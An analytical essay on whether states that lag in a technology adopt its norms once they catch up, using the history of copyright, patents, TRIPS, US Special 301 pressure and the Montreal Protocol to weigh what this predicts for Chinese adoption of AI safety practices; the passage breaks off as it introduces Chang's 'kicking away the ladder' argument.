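# Do lagging states adopt technology norms once they lead, and what does that predict for AI safety?

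## Technology norms, and what it means for a state to lag or lead

United States law gave foreign authors no copyright until 1891, so American publishers could print British novels without paying the writers. Charles Dickens complained of "never deriving sixpence from an enormous American sale of all my books". In the 1980s American officials began pressing China to stop similar copying, and in 1989 China promised Washington a copyright law that would also cover software. Raustiala (2020) compares the two episodes in *Innovation in the Information Age* and predicts that Chinese policy on intellectual property will keep moving toward the American position as the Chinese economy matures.

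Other writers tell a similar story about Japan, and such stories have led to a general claim that states ignore the rules on a technology while they are behind and accept them once they are ahead. The claim matters for artificial intelligence because Chinese developers trail American ones. If it is right, Chinese support for AI safety rules should grow as the gap closes, and pressure before then would probably achieve little. Waiting for China to catch up could be a serious mistake if the claim is wrong or holds only for some kinds of rule.

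### Norms, leaders and laggards

A technology norm is a shared rule, legal or informal, on how people may copy, make, sell or use a technology. *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (Finnemore 2017) gives the standard definition of a norm as "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity", and points out that no government can create such an expectation just by announcing it. The United States condemned commercial cyber espionage (hacking foreign companies to help one's own), but on Finnemore's account a norm began to take shape only when China, Britain and other members of the G20 group of large economies signed on. States may follow a norm they dislike because they value their standing with the others.

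Finnemore also distinguishes norms from principles. "Information ought to be free" is a principle because it doesn't specify who has to do what. A norm requires particular conduct from particular actors, which makes it harder to agree on but lets everyone check whether those actors comply.

A state leads in a technology when its firms or armed forces are the most advanced in it, and lags when they are behind. The labels apply to one technology at one time, so a country can lead in one industry and lag in another.

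A state joins a norm when it signs up to it, enforces the norm when it applies it at home, and champions the norm when it presses other states to accept it. States take these steps in different orders, and some stop partway. Saudi Arabia has signed the convention on discrimination against women, and Finnemore uses it as an example of a government that formally accepts an obligation but doesn't carry it out. China has belonged to the main copyright treaty, the Berne Convention, since 1992, yet Raustiala quotes the US trade office still complaining in 2017 about serious infringement throughout the country. The United States championed intellectual property protection before it joined Berne. A 1984 trade act made weak protection abroad grounds for American retaliation, but American membership began only in March 1989, according to the accession notice from the World Intellectual Property Organization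 (WIPO), the United Nations agency that administers such treaties.

A switch is a state's change from refusing a norm to enforcing or championing it. The term describes the conduct of one state, whereas the better-known scheme in Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* describes how a norm spreads among many. In that scheme, a norm emerges, "cascades" from one state to the next, and is finally internalised by the states that follow it. A norm can be well into its cascade while one large state still refuses it.

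### What copyright, patents and the main treaties require

Most of the historical evidence concerns intellectual property, the legal rights over creations of the mind. WIPO's *What is Intellectual Property?* describes copyright as the rights that creators have over their literary and artistic works, which include novels, films, computer programs and databases. Copyright protects the expression of ideas but not the ideas themselves. A rival of Dickens could write another novel about a London orphan without permission, but under copyright would have needed permission to reprint *Oliver Twist*.

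A patent's owner can stop anyone else from making, using or selling the invention for a limited period (WIPO, 2020), and in exchange must make the technical details public. Firms in a trailing state can therefore read how the invention works, but they can't build it without permission until the patent expires.

The Paris Convention of 1883 covers patents, trademarks and industrial designs. Its central rule is "national treatment", meaning that each member must give the nationals of other members the same protection it gives its own. According to WIPO's *Summary of the Paris Convention for the Protection of Industrial Property (1883)*, an inventor who files for a patent in one member country also has 12 months to file in the others, which must treat the later applications as if they had been filed on the same day as the first. But a patent granted in one country doesn't oblige any other country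 to grant one. A country with weak patent protection can also meet the national treatment rule by giving foreign inventors the same weak protection as its own.

The Berne Convention of 1886 applies the idea of equal treatment to authors. Its present version goes much further. According to WIPO's *Summary of the Berne Convention*, members must protect foreign authors' works automatically, without requiring registration or any other formality, and generally for at least 50 years after the author's death.

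The *Berne Convention, 1886* still required authors to complete the formalities of the country where the work first appeared. It let their exclusive right to authorise translations lapse ten years after publication, and it set no general minimum term of protection. Ten states signed it, not including the United States. When the United States joined a century later, it accepted quite different duties from those it had declined in 1886, so it would be misleading to treat the two decisions as answers to the same question.

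The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, dates from 1994 and took effect on 1 January 1995. It is much more demanding than Paris or Berne. The current text, *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017), requires every WTO member to comply with the main provisions of both older conventions, except Berne's rules on authors' "moral rights", such as the right to claim authorship. Members must also offer patents on products and processes in all fields of technology, with a few permitted exceptions such as surgical methods, and those patents must last at least twenty years from filing. They must protect computer programs as literary works.

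TRIPS also covers what happens after a state passes the required laws. *International and Regional Trade Law* (Weiler, Cho and colleagues, 2016) reprints the WTO's overview, which lists minimum standards, domestic enforcement and dispute settlement as the agreement's main features. Members must provide civil and criminal procedures, remedies and border measures that let rights holders act against copying. A member that thinks another has fallen short can bring a WTO dispute. Developing countries got extra time to comply but eventually face the same obligations.

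Joining the WTO required accepting TRIPS, and Raustiala writes that many governments with serious objections "swallowed hard" and accepted it for the trade benefits. Making one benefit, such as market access, depend on accepting a rule in another field is called issue linkage. Because of this linkage, a state's membership of TRIPS after 1995 is good evidence that it wanted to be in the WTO, but fairly weak evidence that it wanted strong patents.

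### Norms that protect a leader and norms that restrain it

Patent rules are a protective norm, one that guards what the leader already has. The state whose firms own the most inventions worth copying gains the most when everyone else respects patents, so it has a reason to promote them.

A restraining norm, such as the ban on landmines, limits what the leader itself may build or do. Finnemore recounts that civil society groups led the campaign for the ban in the 1990s, with Canada coordinating, over objections from more powerful states. She thinks the campaign succeeded partly because nobody suspected these actors of pursuing a geopolitical agenda. A military power that accepts such a ban gives up a weapon it could have used. Being ahead gives it no extra reason to agree and, if anything, gives it more to lose.

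Some rules both protect the leader and restrain it, for instance by burdening the leader a little and its pursuers a lot. Still, the distinction limits what we can learn about AI from the history of copyright and patents, which is almost entirely about protective norms. Even if every state had embraced patents as it caught up, we still wouldn't know how states treat rules that restrain them.

### AI safety practices and China's place in AI

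A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. An AI safety practice is a step a developer takes to find or limit severe risks, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release, publishing the results, or releasing the model in stages. A company can adopt or drop such a practice on its own.

An AI safety regime is a set of rules that obliges many developers to follow such practices, with some way to check whether they comply. It might rest on national laws, a treaty or an agreement among companies. Under Finnemore's distinction between principles and norms, "AI should be safe" is a principle, which governments can sign without committing to much. "Every developer tests for these capabilities before release and publishes what it finds" could become a norm, because it would be clear who had failed to do what.

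Most AI safety practices restrain the developer that adopts them, but the AI industry also has norms that protect a developer's investment. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, often stronger, model. A rule against distilling a competitor's model without permission would protect the leader's investment much as a patent does. If Chinese developers began to support such a rule once they had models worth copying, this would fit the American copyright story, but it would be weak evidence that they were about to accept limits on what they themselves may train.

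China is the main trailing state in AI because its developers are behind but close enough that they could realistically catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. Computing power is one reason for the gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, an American frontier developer, spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. China is also already under pressure from the United States. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the troubles facing Chinese AI companies. So if China changes its position on an AI rule, there may be at least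 two possible explanations, its progress in catching up and American pressure.

### Four dates for each case

Dating four events in each historical case helps to tell such explanations apart: when the state took the lead in the technology, joined the norm, began to enforce it, and began to champion it. One can then compare the order of these events and look for what changed just before each.

The catching-up explanation predicts that a state will enforce a norm only after its own firms have moved ahead. If a state joined while it was still far behind, its lead can't have been the cause. The cause may be another recent change, such as a threat of tariffs, an offer of market access or a new export industry. In 1989, for example, the US trade office put China on its "priority watch list" of countries with poor intellectual property protection. China then promised a copyright law and passed it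 in 1990, and the Berne Convention took effect there in 1992. Raustiala notes that China was very poor at the time. It joined soon after foreign pressure and well before it had any lead. Whether such pressure also explains China's later enforcement is a separate question, so joining and enforcement need to be dated separately.

A state's lead is harder to date than a treaty, because leadership arrives gradually and depends on the measure. China issued more patents than the United States in 2015, but Raustiala warns that patent counts are an imprecise measure of innovation and suspects that many of these patents are weak. In AI, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, puts the performance gap between the top models at around 3 percent, which sounds like a near tie, while a lag of several months sounds like a clear second place. The start of enforcement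 can also be hard to date. The American law of 1891 protected foreign authors only if they had their books manufactured in the United States, so a stricter definition of enforcement might give a later date. A case should count for less when the order of events depends on such choices.

The United States, Japan and China come up repeatedly in this debate because they fit the pattern: each grew strong in technology and tightened its rules. Countries that tightened their rules without catching up get far less attention. Haiti and Liberia, for example, were among the ten original signatories of the Berne Convention on copyright, though neither was a leader in world publishing. The familiar cases also aren't independent of one another, since the United States, after changing its own position, spent decades pushing other countries to change theirs.

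TRIPS makes it even harder to tell whether gaining a technological lead causes a state to tighten its rules, because it raised the minimum standard for every WTO member. Any member that has caught up technologically since 1995 will show both a growing lead and tighter rules, even if the two are unrelated. A handful of cases that writers picked because they fit can show that this sequence is possible, but not that states generally follow it. One clear counterexample can show that it isn't universal. Raustiala's forecast for China relies heavily on one country's history, and he expects any convergence to be slow.

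## The view that states adopt norms once they have something to protect

Raustiala's forecast for China rests on the general argument that a state protects ideas once its own firms own enough of them to gain from protection. In *China's Record on Intellectual Property Rights Is Getting Better and Better*, Huang and Smith (2019) make the stronger claim that countries don't build strong intellectual property systems until domestic innovation has replaced their reliance on foreign knowledge. Manta and Ottervik (2019), in *Blunting the Later-Mover Advantage*, describe the same pattern in the United States, Japan and China.

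On this view, a trailing state tolerates copying because it currently benefits from it, and will behave differently when its interests change. Some writers instead trace Chinese copying to a Confucian tradition in which imitating a master's work is a form of tribute. Raustiala considers the influence of culture unclear, and the United States copied on a large scale without any such tradition.

### How a state changes sides

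A poor country benefits from copying at first, because it has few inventors and most of the technology it could use comes from abroad. Huang and Smith point out that foreign knowledge arrives through trade, licensing, investment and reverse engineering as well as theft, and that most of these channels are legitimate. Strict protection would make some of them slower or more expensive while helping very few local firms.

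Some firms that copy later learn to design their own products. Manta and Ottervik stress that copying isn't enough, because the countries that caught up also had, or built, the schools and institutions they needed to improve on what they copied. Once firms have their own designs, they lose sales to local copyists and ask their government to enforce intellectual property laws more strictly. Firms that expand overseas want protection there too, and Raustiala sees this interest growing at Huawei, Alibaba and Xiaomi. Chinese firms have also learned to use these laws against foreigners, and in 2016 one won an injunction against iPhone 6 sales in Beijing.

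Eventually the state enforces the norm at home and champions it abroad. Manta and Ottervik argue that a rising state goes beyond protecting its inventors at home because it fears its own imitators. In their terms, a country can be a "later-mover" relative to one rival and an "earlier-mover" relative to another. As companies outsource their manufacturing, their designs and brands become their main assets, and firms in poorer countries can copy these. By the late 1980s, for instance, Japan faced growing competition from South Korea. A rising state therefore has a reason to want strong international rules even if no richer state is pressing it.

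The same reasoning implies that a state could switch back. Manta and Ottervik suggest that China may one day demand protection against copying by the United States. Huang and Smith describe a partial reversal in 1917, when the United States, by then an innovator but well behind Germany in chemicals, let its government seize German-owned patents and sell them to American firms. The two countries were at war, so this example is only suggestive.

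Firms with inventions to protect don't always want stricter rules. American drug companies tend to lobby for stronger patents, but large software companies often prefer weaker ones because, as Manta and Ottervik note, they fear being held hostage by small firms that own a key patent. Governments may also have reasons to tolerate copying for longer. Raustiala expects change to be slow partly because cheap imitations give poorer Chinese people some version of goods they couldn't otherwise afford.

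### When protection starts to pay

We can write the state's choice as a simple inequality. Let H be what the country gains each year by protecting its own people's ideas, and let F be the extra amount it pays foreigners when it protects theirs. Strong protection is worthwhile when

**H > F**

H is smaller than the sales home innovators lose to copyists, because when one local firm copies another, most of the money stays in the country. The country as a whole gains only from inventions that nobody would have made without protection, and from any extra income its firms earn abroad.

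In an example with invented numbers, a country starts with few inventors. Strong protection would lead its firms to produce new inventions worth $1 billion a year, but its people would pay foreign owners an extra $5 billion. The country would lose $4 billion a year, so it lets people copy. Thirty years later it has many more engineers, and protection would lead to new home inventions worth $20 billion a year. The extra payments to foreign owners would also be higher, at $12 billion, because the economy has grown and uses more foreign technology. Protection would now bring a net gain of $8 billion a year.

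In this example the country switches while still paying foreigners large sums, and it doesn't have to lead the world in anything. A country can have something to protect long before it is ahead, so the inequality supports a weaker claim than "states adopt norms only once they lead."

The date of the switch also depends on politics. Innovators who lose sales may organise and win stricter laws before H exceeds F. If the copyists employ more people, they may delay those laws until long after it does.

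The inequality also assumes that a state can't protect home ideas without protecting foreign ones. A state that could protect only its own citizens would get most of H without incurring F, and might never switch. The United States did roughly this with its 1790 copyright act, which protected American authors and expressly allowed the reprinting of foreign books. So something has to link home protection to foreign protection, which could be a treaty that requires equal treatment, other countries' refusal to protect a state's authors until it protects theirs, or home authors' complaints that they can't compete with foreign work that publishers reprint without payment.

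In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation in Developing Countries*, Chen and Puttitanun (2002) formally model a similar trade-off. The developing country in their model has two industries. In one, a foreign company sells a superior patented product and a local firm tries to imitate it. In the other, one local firm can invest in a better product and another local firm can copy the result. The government sets one level of protection for both industries. Stricter protection reduces the competition the foreign company faces, which raises prices for local buyers, but it also encourages the local innovator to invest. The best level is where the harm from a little more protection in the first industry equals the benefit in the second.

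The model leaves out foreign pressure to test whether a country would ever tighten its patent rules for domestic reasons alone. In the model, a country would do so, but perhaps only after loosening them. A very poor country can hardly imitate advanced products, so it loses little by protecting foreign patents. As its firms become more skilled, they may get better at imitation sooner than at invention, and the losses from strict protection then grow faster than the gains. Later, their ability to invent catches up. In the paper's numerical example, the best level of protection follows a U-shaped curve that is shallow on the left. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is about 0.67 at the lowest stage of development, dips to about 0.63, and then climbs to about 0.83 at the highest stage the example allows.

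### What comparisons across countries show

Ginarte and Park (1997), in *Determinants of patent rights*, studied why some countries protect patents more strongly than others. They scored the patent laws of 110 countries at five-year intervals from 1960 to 1990, based on which inventions the law covered, how long protection lasted, which treaties the country had joined, how owners could legally enforce their rights and how they could lose them. They then used regressions, which estimate how one quantity varies with others, to find what predicted a high score.

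Richer countries had stronger patent laws, but income itself seemed to matter less than research and development spending, freer markets and openness to trade, which tend to accompany it. Research spending predicted stronger protection only in countries whose research sector had passed a critical size, and made no difference in the poorer economies. This fits the view well, because a patent system is expensive to set up and run, and a country with few inventors has little reason to build one.

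Chen and Puttitanun tested their U-shape on 64 developing countries, using the same index of patent law and data for every fifth year from 1975 to 1995. They used a fixed-effects regression, which tracks changes within each country and so removes lasting differences between countries, such as their legal traditions. Protection fell as income rose to about $2,010 per person in 1995 dollars, and increased with income above that level. They again reported a U-shape in the final version, published under the same title with data up to 2000 (Chen and Puttitanun 2005).

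That turning point is far below the $20,000 to $25,000 per person at which, according to Huang and Smith, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan stopped being regular targets of American complaints. The lower figure may mark when a country starts to improve its laws, while the higher one marks when the American trade office is satisfied with how it treats rights holders. If both figures are roughly right, a country can take decades to get from tightening its laws to satisfying the leading state.

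Both regressions have trouble separating law from practice, because the patent index records whether legal means of enforcement exist, and a country with good laws and lax courts can score highly. In *Factors contributing to the strength of national patent protection and enforcement*, Papageorgiadis, Wang and Magkonis therefore studied both the laws and their enforcement in 43 WTO members from 1998 to 2011. Their enforcement measure draws on reports and on people's perceptions of how well courts, patent offices and police do their jobs. Higher research spending and income predicted both stronger laws and stronger enforcement. Countries where people filed more patent and trademark applications also enforced patents better. This last result is probably the most useful for the view, since TRIPS obliged these countries to pass certain laws but left them much more freedom over enforcement.

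### Why these results don't settle the cause

The regressions show that countries with more research tend to protect patents more, but not that research caused the protection. Stronger protection may also encourage research, and Chen and Puttitanun find that it increases patent applications by residents. Companies may file more patents where they already trust the courts.

Even that finding is disputed. *Intellectual Property Rights Protection and Trade* (Auriol, Biancini and Paillacar, 2022) found, using data on 112 countries, that stricter protection reduced patenting by firms in developing countries, possibly because they could no longer learn by imitating. If so, H could be small or even negative for many countries that are still catching up, and they would have little reason of their own to tighten their rules. Both studies try to separate the effect of protection on innovation from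 the reverse effect, but their statistical methods depend on assumptions that are hard to check. The result from Auriol and colleagues probably deserves somewhat more weight because they pay more attention to trade.

They also argue that earlier work on the U-shape omitted an important influence, access to foreign markets. In their data, a country's level of intellectual property protection varies with the size of its trading partners' markets, and the whole effect comes from partners whose own protection is strong. A growing economy that exports more to such partners could tighten its rules to keep its customers. In a regression on income alone, this might look like an effect of development.

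The left side of the U may not describe any country's history. Briggs (2010), in *Intellectual property rights and development*, attributes the U-shape to differences between countries, because states rarely weaken protection once they have it, barring something like a change of regime. La Croix and Liu (2009), in *The Effect of GDP Growth on Pharmaceutical Patent Protection, 1945-2005*, studied drug patents in 154 countries and found no U-shape within any of them, although one appeared when they compared countries in some single years.

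This is possible even though the method relies on changes within countries, because a fixed-effects regression fits one curve to all countries, and the poor ones determine its left side. If several poor countries became poorer while keeping or improving their laws, the regression would show protection falling as income rises, although no country had loosened its laws.

The view could be true even if the left side of the U isn't real, since it needs only the part where protection rises with development. La Croix and Liu's evidence for that part is mixed, because some of their estimates show protection for drugs rising steadily with income and others don't.

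None of these studies measures technological leadership directly. Income and research spending are rough substitutes, and a country can have plenty of both without leading in any industry. The 64 countries in Chen and Puttitanun's 2002 sample include South Korea and India but not the United States, Japan or China. Manta and Ottervik call for a larger sample than their three cases. The regressions provide one, but they don't show who lobbied for a law or what changed just before it passed.

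### What the view predicts for AI

Applying the argument to AI safety takes an extra step, because a safety practice protects other people as well as the model's owner. A developer far behind the frontier has few customers to lose after an accident. A thief could find a better model elsewhere, and the developer's model adds little to the harm that stronger ones already make possible. Safety tests would take time and staff that the developer would rather spend on catching up.

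A trailing developer's incentives change as its models improve. An accident could drive away paying customers or provoke the government, and the models become worth stealing. The developer can also no longer assume that the worst misuse will involve someone else's model. So the view predicts that trailing developers will adopt safety practices as their models become valuable and dangerous, even without much foreign pressure.

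This view also suggests that the strongest Chinese developers will act before the weaker ones. They are likely to start with measures that protect their investment, such as guarding a model's parameters against theft or ending free downloads of them, and only later adopt measures that mostly benefit outsiders, such as publishing unflattering test results. The leading companies might then ask Beijing to impose the same rules on their smaller competitors. If Manta and Ottervik are right about rising states, Chinese officials are also likely to begin wanting international rules, because they will worry about developers in other countries copying or misusing Chinese models.

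The prediction is less certain for companies than for states. A patent owner gets most of the benefit when a court enforces the patent, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people other than its developer. Suppose a test costs a developer $20 million and prevents $200 million of expected harm, but the developer would bear only $10 million of that harm. The developer would lose $10 million by running the test, however advanced its models are. A government that counted all the harm would require the test, and one that counted only the harm to its own citizens might too, if enough of the harm fell on them.

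Huang and Smith warn that trying to slow Chinese innovation would weaken China's incentive to protect intellectual property. By the same logic, export controls on AI chips could delay Chinese interest in safety rules by keeping Chinese models less capable for longer. Policymakers would have to weigh that delay against any safety benefit from the controls.

The expected delay depends on whether a state's absolute or relative position matters more. Manta and Ottervik think intellectual property laws track both. In AI, a state can advance in absolute terms without catching up to the leader. A Chinese model seven months behind the best American one may be about as dangerous as the American models of seven months earlier. If absolute capability drives the adoption of safety practices, Chinese developers should adopt each practice some months after their American rivals reached the same level of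 danger, even if they never catch up. If relative position matters more, they may wait until they are level or ahead.

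## The view that states adopt norms when refusal becomes costly

Until 1991 Chile refused to grant patents on medicines because it wanted to keep drugs affordable. It then changed its law, although it was far from being a world leader in drug research. Sell (2003), in *Private Power, Public Law*, traces the change to a trade association, the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers of America, which wanted 25 years of protection. The association rejected Chile's first draft in 1990 and said it was satisfied when a later version offered 15 years.

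Chile's change of law fits the rival explanation that a trailing state accepts a norm when other states make refusing worse for it than complying. Such a state may adopt the norm long before its own firms have much to protect, or may never adopt it if nobody presses it to.

Sell argues that American companies could change foreign laws because institutions in Washington gave them the means of economic coercion, and that the same companies would have achieved little if they had been based in Burma. She gives a similar account of TRIPS, for which a committee of twelve American chief executives campaigned. But wealth and access didn't guarantee success. The drug company Pfizer also led a campaign for world rules on foreign investment, and the resulting agreement disappointed its business supporters. So the success of such pressure also depends on how well firms organise and whether they can persuade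 their own government to take up the cause.

### Why catching up might not be enough

Some critics reject the "natural evolution" view that China will follow the American path as its firms innovate. They argue that innovators in a democracy can lobby legislators and sue copyists in independent courts. In China, the Communist Party controls both the legislature and the courts, and it may side with a copyist that employs many people or has better connections.

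Their most serious point is that a government that controls its courts could enforce its own firms' patents and neglect foreign ones. It might then have no reason to start protecting foreign patents, however inventive its own firms became. But the United States eventually stopped protecting only its own authors, so selective protection doesn't have to be permanent.

The critics want other countries, preferably acting together, to make refusal more damaging for China. China can threaten to shut out of its market any company that complains, so each company has a reason to keep quiet even if all of them would gain by complaining together. Still, the critics expect lasting change to need support from inside China as well as foreign pressure. If Chinese courts ruled impartially for foreigners, Chinese plaintiffs would demand the same treatment, and the courts might eventually rule against the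 Party.

### How issue linkage changes the calculation

The poor country in the earlier example refuses strong patent protection because it would lose $4 billion a year. Now suppose its largest customer threatens tariffs that would cost it $6 billion a year. Refusing has become more expensive than accepting, and the country accepts, although it has no more inventors than before. Let T be the trade benefit that a country keeps or gains only by accepting the rule. The country now weighs T together with H, its gain from protecting home ideas, against F, its extra payments to foreigners, and accepts when

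**H + T > F**

An offer of new market access worth $6 billion would change the country's decision just as well as the threat, but would leave it $2 billion a year better off than it was before the bargain. If the country gives in to the threat instead, it is $4 billion a year worse off and has good reason to comply as little as it can.

The threat also has to be credible. If officials think there is only an even chance that the tariffs will follow, their expected loss from refusing is $3 billion, and refusing costs less than complying.

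### Section 301 and Special 301

American trade law makes this kind of linkage routine. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) to investigate foreign trade practices and respond with tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026), USTR can open an investigation itself, or any interested party can file a complaint, and USTR then has 45 days to decide whether to investigate. Once it opens an investigation, it must request talks with the foreign government and invite public comments before deciding whether the practice burdens American commerce and how to respond.

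Congress added Special 301 in 1988, under which USTR reviews each year how well other countries protect intellectual property. The mildest listing is the Watch List, followed by the Priority Watch List, and the worst offenders become "priority foreign countries". Industry groups supply many of the complaints. The International Intellectual Property Alliance (IIPA), which represents copyright industries, nominated 19 countries for the 2026 lists. Its *Special 301 Report* calls using this leverage "a full-time process".

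In April 2026 USTR (2026) listed 26 of the more than 100 trading partners it had reviewed, and named Vietnam as the only priority foreign country. The Federal Register's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation and Request for Public Comments* (2026) explains that the law reserves this label for countries that have the most harmful practices and aren't negotiating in good faith or making significant progress in talks. A government may therefore be able to avoid the label by negotiating. According to the notice, USTR had 30 days to decide whether to investigate Vietnam, opened a case on 29 May, and then had six months to reach a decision, with a possible extension of three. USTR has since extended the deadline to 28 February 2027, The Nation Thailand reports in *US extends Vietnam intellectual property inquiry to February 2027* (2026).

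A country can face tariffs under this law even if it complies fully with TRIPS. *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (Schwarzenberg, 2020) points out that the tariffs can also fall on any of its goods, including goods unrelated to the dispute. Vietnam's shoemakers could therefore lose their American customers because the country failed to close down pirate film sites. This breadth makes the threat more powerful, but it also creates opponents. Tesla, Samsung and makers of footwear and clothing have opposed further tariffs on Vietnam.

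Vietnam has another reason to make concessions. VietNamNet's *US proposes additional tariffs of up to 35% on Vietnamese goods* (2026) reports that the proposed rate could drop to 20 percent if the two countries reach a trade agreement. That proposal apparently comes from a different investigation, into excess industrial capacity. But intellectual property has been part of the trade talks, so a promise to police copyright could help Vietnam win lower tariffs on unrelated goods.

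It is harder to say how often the method works. Schwarzenberg writes only that these laws "arguably" prompted many countries to adopt and enforce intellectual property laws. USTR sent Vietnam a plan for improvements in 2020 and a revised one in 2023, and says it got very little in return. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Special 301 Report*, Argentina moved to the milder list in 2026 after it promised stronger protection in a trade agreement. Chile and China were on the Priority Watch List that year, decades after they first changed their laws under American pressure. Pressure seems more likely to produce particular concessions than to end the dispute.

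### The Montreal Protocol

Patents and copyright mostly protect the leader, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits what its own members may make and use, which makes it a useful test. It covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs were cheap, safe to handle and common in refrigerators. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998.

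The Montreal Protocol made it expensive for countries to stay outside the treaty. As the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains, members had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also had to ban imports from non-members of listed products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could escape the bans on the chemicals only by showing that it complied with the treaty's limits.

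Members considered extending the bans to goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. They dropped the idea in 1993 because detecting such use would have been very expensive and sometimes impossible.

The treaty also gave developing countries that used few of these chemicals ten extra years to comply. China and India still refused to join. Talbot's *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* describes what they stood to lose. China had invested in twelve CFC plants when fewer than one in ten Chinese families owned a refrigerator. India's CFC use was growing by 30 percent a year. One common CFC refrigerant cost 50 cents a pound in 1987, while forecasters expected a substitute to cost $3 a pound in 1994. At a 1989 conference, China's environment commissioner said the country wouldn't take part without support.

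The richer members had good reason to bargain because, as Talbot notes, world CFC use would triple if developing countries outside the treaty began to consume at developed countries' rates. In London in June 1990, members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of compliance. It was to have $160 million for its first three years, or $240 million if China and India joined the treaty.

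Both countries also demanded access to the new technology. Industrialised members refused to give up patent rights but accepted a right of appeal for developing countries that didn't receive effective technology. India's environment minister complained that the country's $40 million share was far less than its possible $600 million bill. Even so, both delegations left London ready to recommend ratification. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

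Neither country led in the replacement chemicals, which DuPont and other large Western companies were developing. Both stayed out of the 1987 treaty, then accepted a stricter one once it came with money. This is strong evidence that a trailing state can accept a restraining norm without first taking the lead.

It is less clear which part of the bargain persuaded them. The OECD warns that the effect of the trade measures is hard to separate from the effect of the rest of the bargain, and scientific evidence of ozone damage was also growing. China and India said they wanted money and technology, but governments negotiating over a fund have a reason to overstate their reluctance. The leading states may also have accepted the treaty more easily because their companies expected to sell the substitutes.

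### Laws on paper

The main objection to this view is that pressure produces laws without enforcement. In the numerical example, enforcing strong patents would cost the poor country $4 billion a year. Suppose passing the law without enforcing it would cost only $0.5 billion. That would be the cheapest choice if it reduced the chance of the $6 billion tariff to below about 58 percent.

USTR complains of something similar in Vietnam. Vietnamese law allows years in prison for copyright infringement, yet the defendants in recent prosecutions received suspended sentences and fairly low fines. Customs officers have had the power to stop suspected counterfeits on their own initiative since 2022, but they have rarely used it. USTR is building a case against Vietnam, so its account isn't neutral, but the gap between the penalties in the law and the sentences in court is fairly easy to check.

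Supporters of pressure can reply that people inside the country can use even an unenforced law. A copyright law that a parliament passes to please the US government also allows a local film studio to sue a local pirate. If enough studios sue, lawyers specialise, judges gain experience, and the studios ask for tougher penalties. The Chinese firm that won an order against iPhone sales in 2016 shows that local companies can use these laws even against the foreigners who wanted strong protection.

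This reply is largely consistent with the view that states act once they have something to protect, since a studio will sue only if it has films worth copying. A state may therefore pass a law because of pressure and start to enforce it when its own industries grow.

The Multilateral Fund reduced the problem by paying for the changes. By 1997 the World Bank had $250 million of projects that would phase out over 50,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, about a quarter of what developing countries still used. A factory that has replaced its equipment has little reason to return to CFCs, even if foreign governments stop watching. But paying for compliance can be slow. The United Nations Development Programme had spent only $62 million of its $158 million share by mid-1997.

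### What the view predicts for AI

If this view is right, China's response to AI safety rules will depend mainly on what it would lose by refusing, and much less on how close its developers are to the frontier. Any change should come soon after a threat, an offer or a deadline. Chinese developers that sell abroad should adopt the rules before those that sell only at home, because foreign governments could make safety tests a condition of sale.

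The benefit has to depend on accepting the rule. Export controls on chips hurt Chinese developers, but they give Beijing no reason to accept safety rules if it expects the controls to stay whatever it does. T would then be zero, however much damage the controls caused. Offering to relax some controls in return for testing that outsiders could check would make T positive, although Washington would have to weigh the benefits against the help that more chips would give Chinese developers.

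Threats are also riskier against China than against a small country like Chile. After the United States put tariffs on around $370 billion of Chinese imports in 2018, China retaliated against $100 billion of American goods. Chinese officials might reasonably doubt that Washington would accept such costs again over AI safety, so offers may work better than threats.

American pressure may not focus on safety. The companies Sell describes campaigned for intellectual property laws abroad because copying cost them money. American AI developers have a similar reason to demand rules against distillation. They have less to gain from Chinese safety tests, although they might want their competitors to bear the same costs.

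An agreement like the ozone treaty could close members' markets to untested models and help trailing developers pay for tests. Governments could probably block a paid chatbot more easily than an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves. It would be even harder to identify software that a company had written with an untested model, much as inspectors couldn't tell which electronics a factory had cleaned with CFCs.

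A long grace period for lagging AI developers would be dangerous. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten more years to use CFCs because they used so little, but an AI developer seven months behind could match today's best models before even a one-year exemption expired.

Developers under pressure would probably begin with practices that outsiders can see, such as publishing a safety policy, and delay expensive tests until someone could check them. If they were acting mainly to protect their own investment, they would more likely start by securing their models against theft.

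## The view that leaders resist norms that restrain them

A third view is that leading states promote norms that protect what they have and resist norms that restrain them, and that a trailing state that takes the lead will start to do the same. Catching up can therefore make a state less willing to accept norms. By contrast, catching up makes states more willing if they accept norms once they have something to protect, and makes little difference if they accept norms under pressure.

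A government that calls for a ban on a weapon while its engineers are behind may lose interest once they are ahead, and may become more supportive of rules that stop others from getting the technology. This view and the catching-up explanation make the same prediction about patents, so only cases involving norms that restrain leaders can distinguish them. Leaders sometimes resist even parts of a norm they champion, as the United States did when it kept exceptions to its own copyright commitments.

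### Kicking away the ladder

The development economist Ha-Joon Chang makes the best-known economic version of this argument in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002). He argues that today's rich countries built their industries with tariffs and subsidies, and often with weak patent laws or none, and now press poorer countries not to use the same policies. The title comes from Friedrich List, a nineteenth-century German economist, who thought that Britain, having reached the top, preached free trade so that Germany and the United States couldn't climb up after it.

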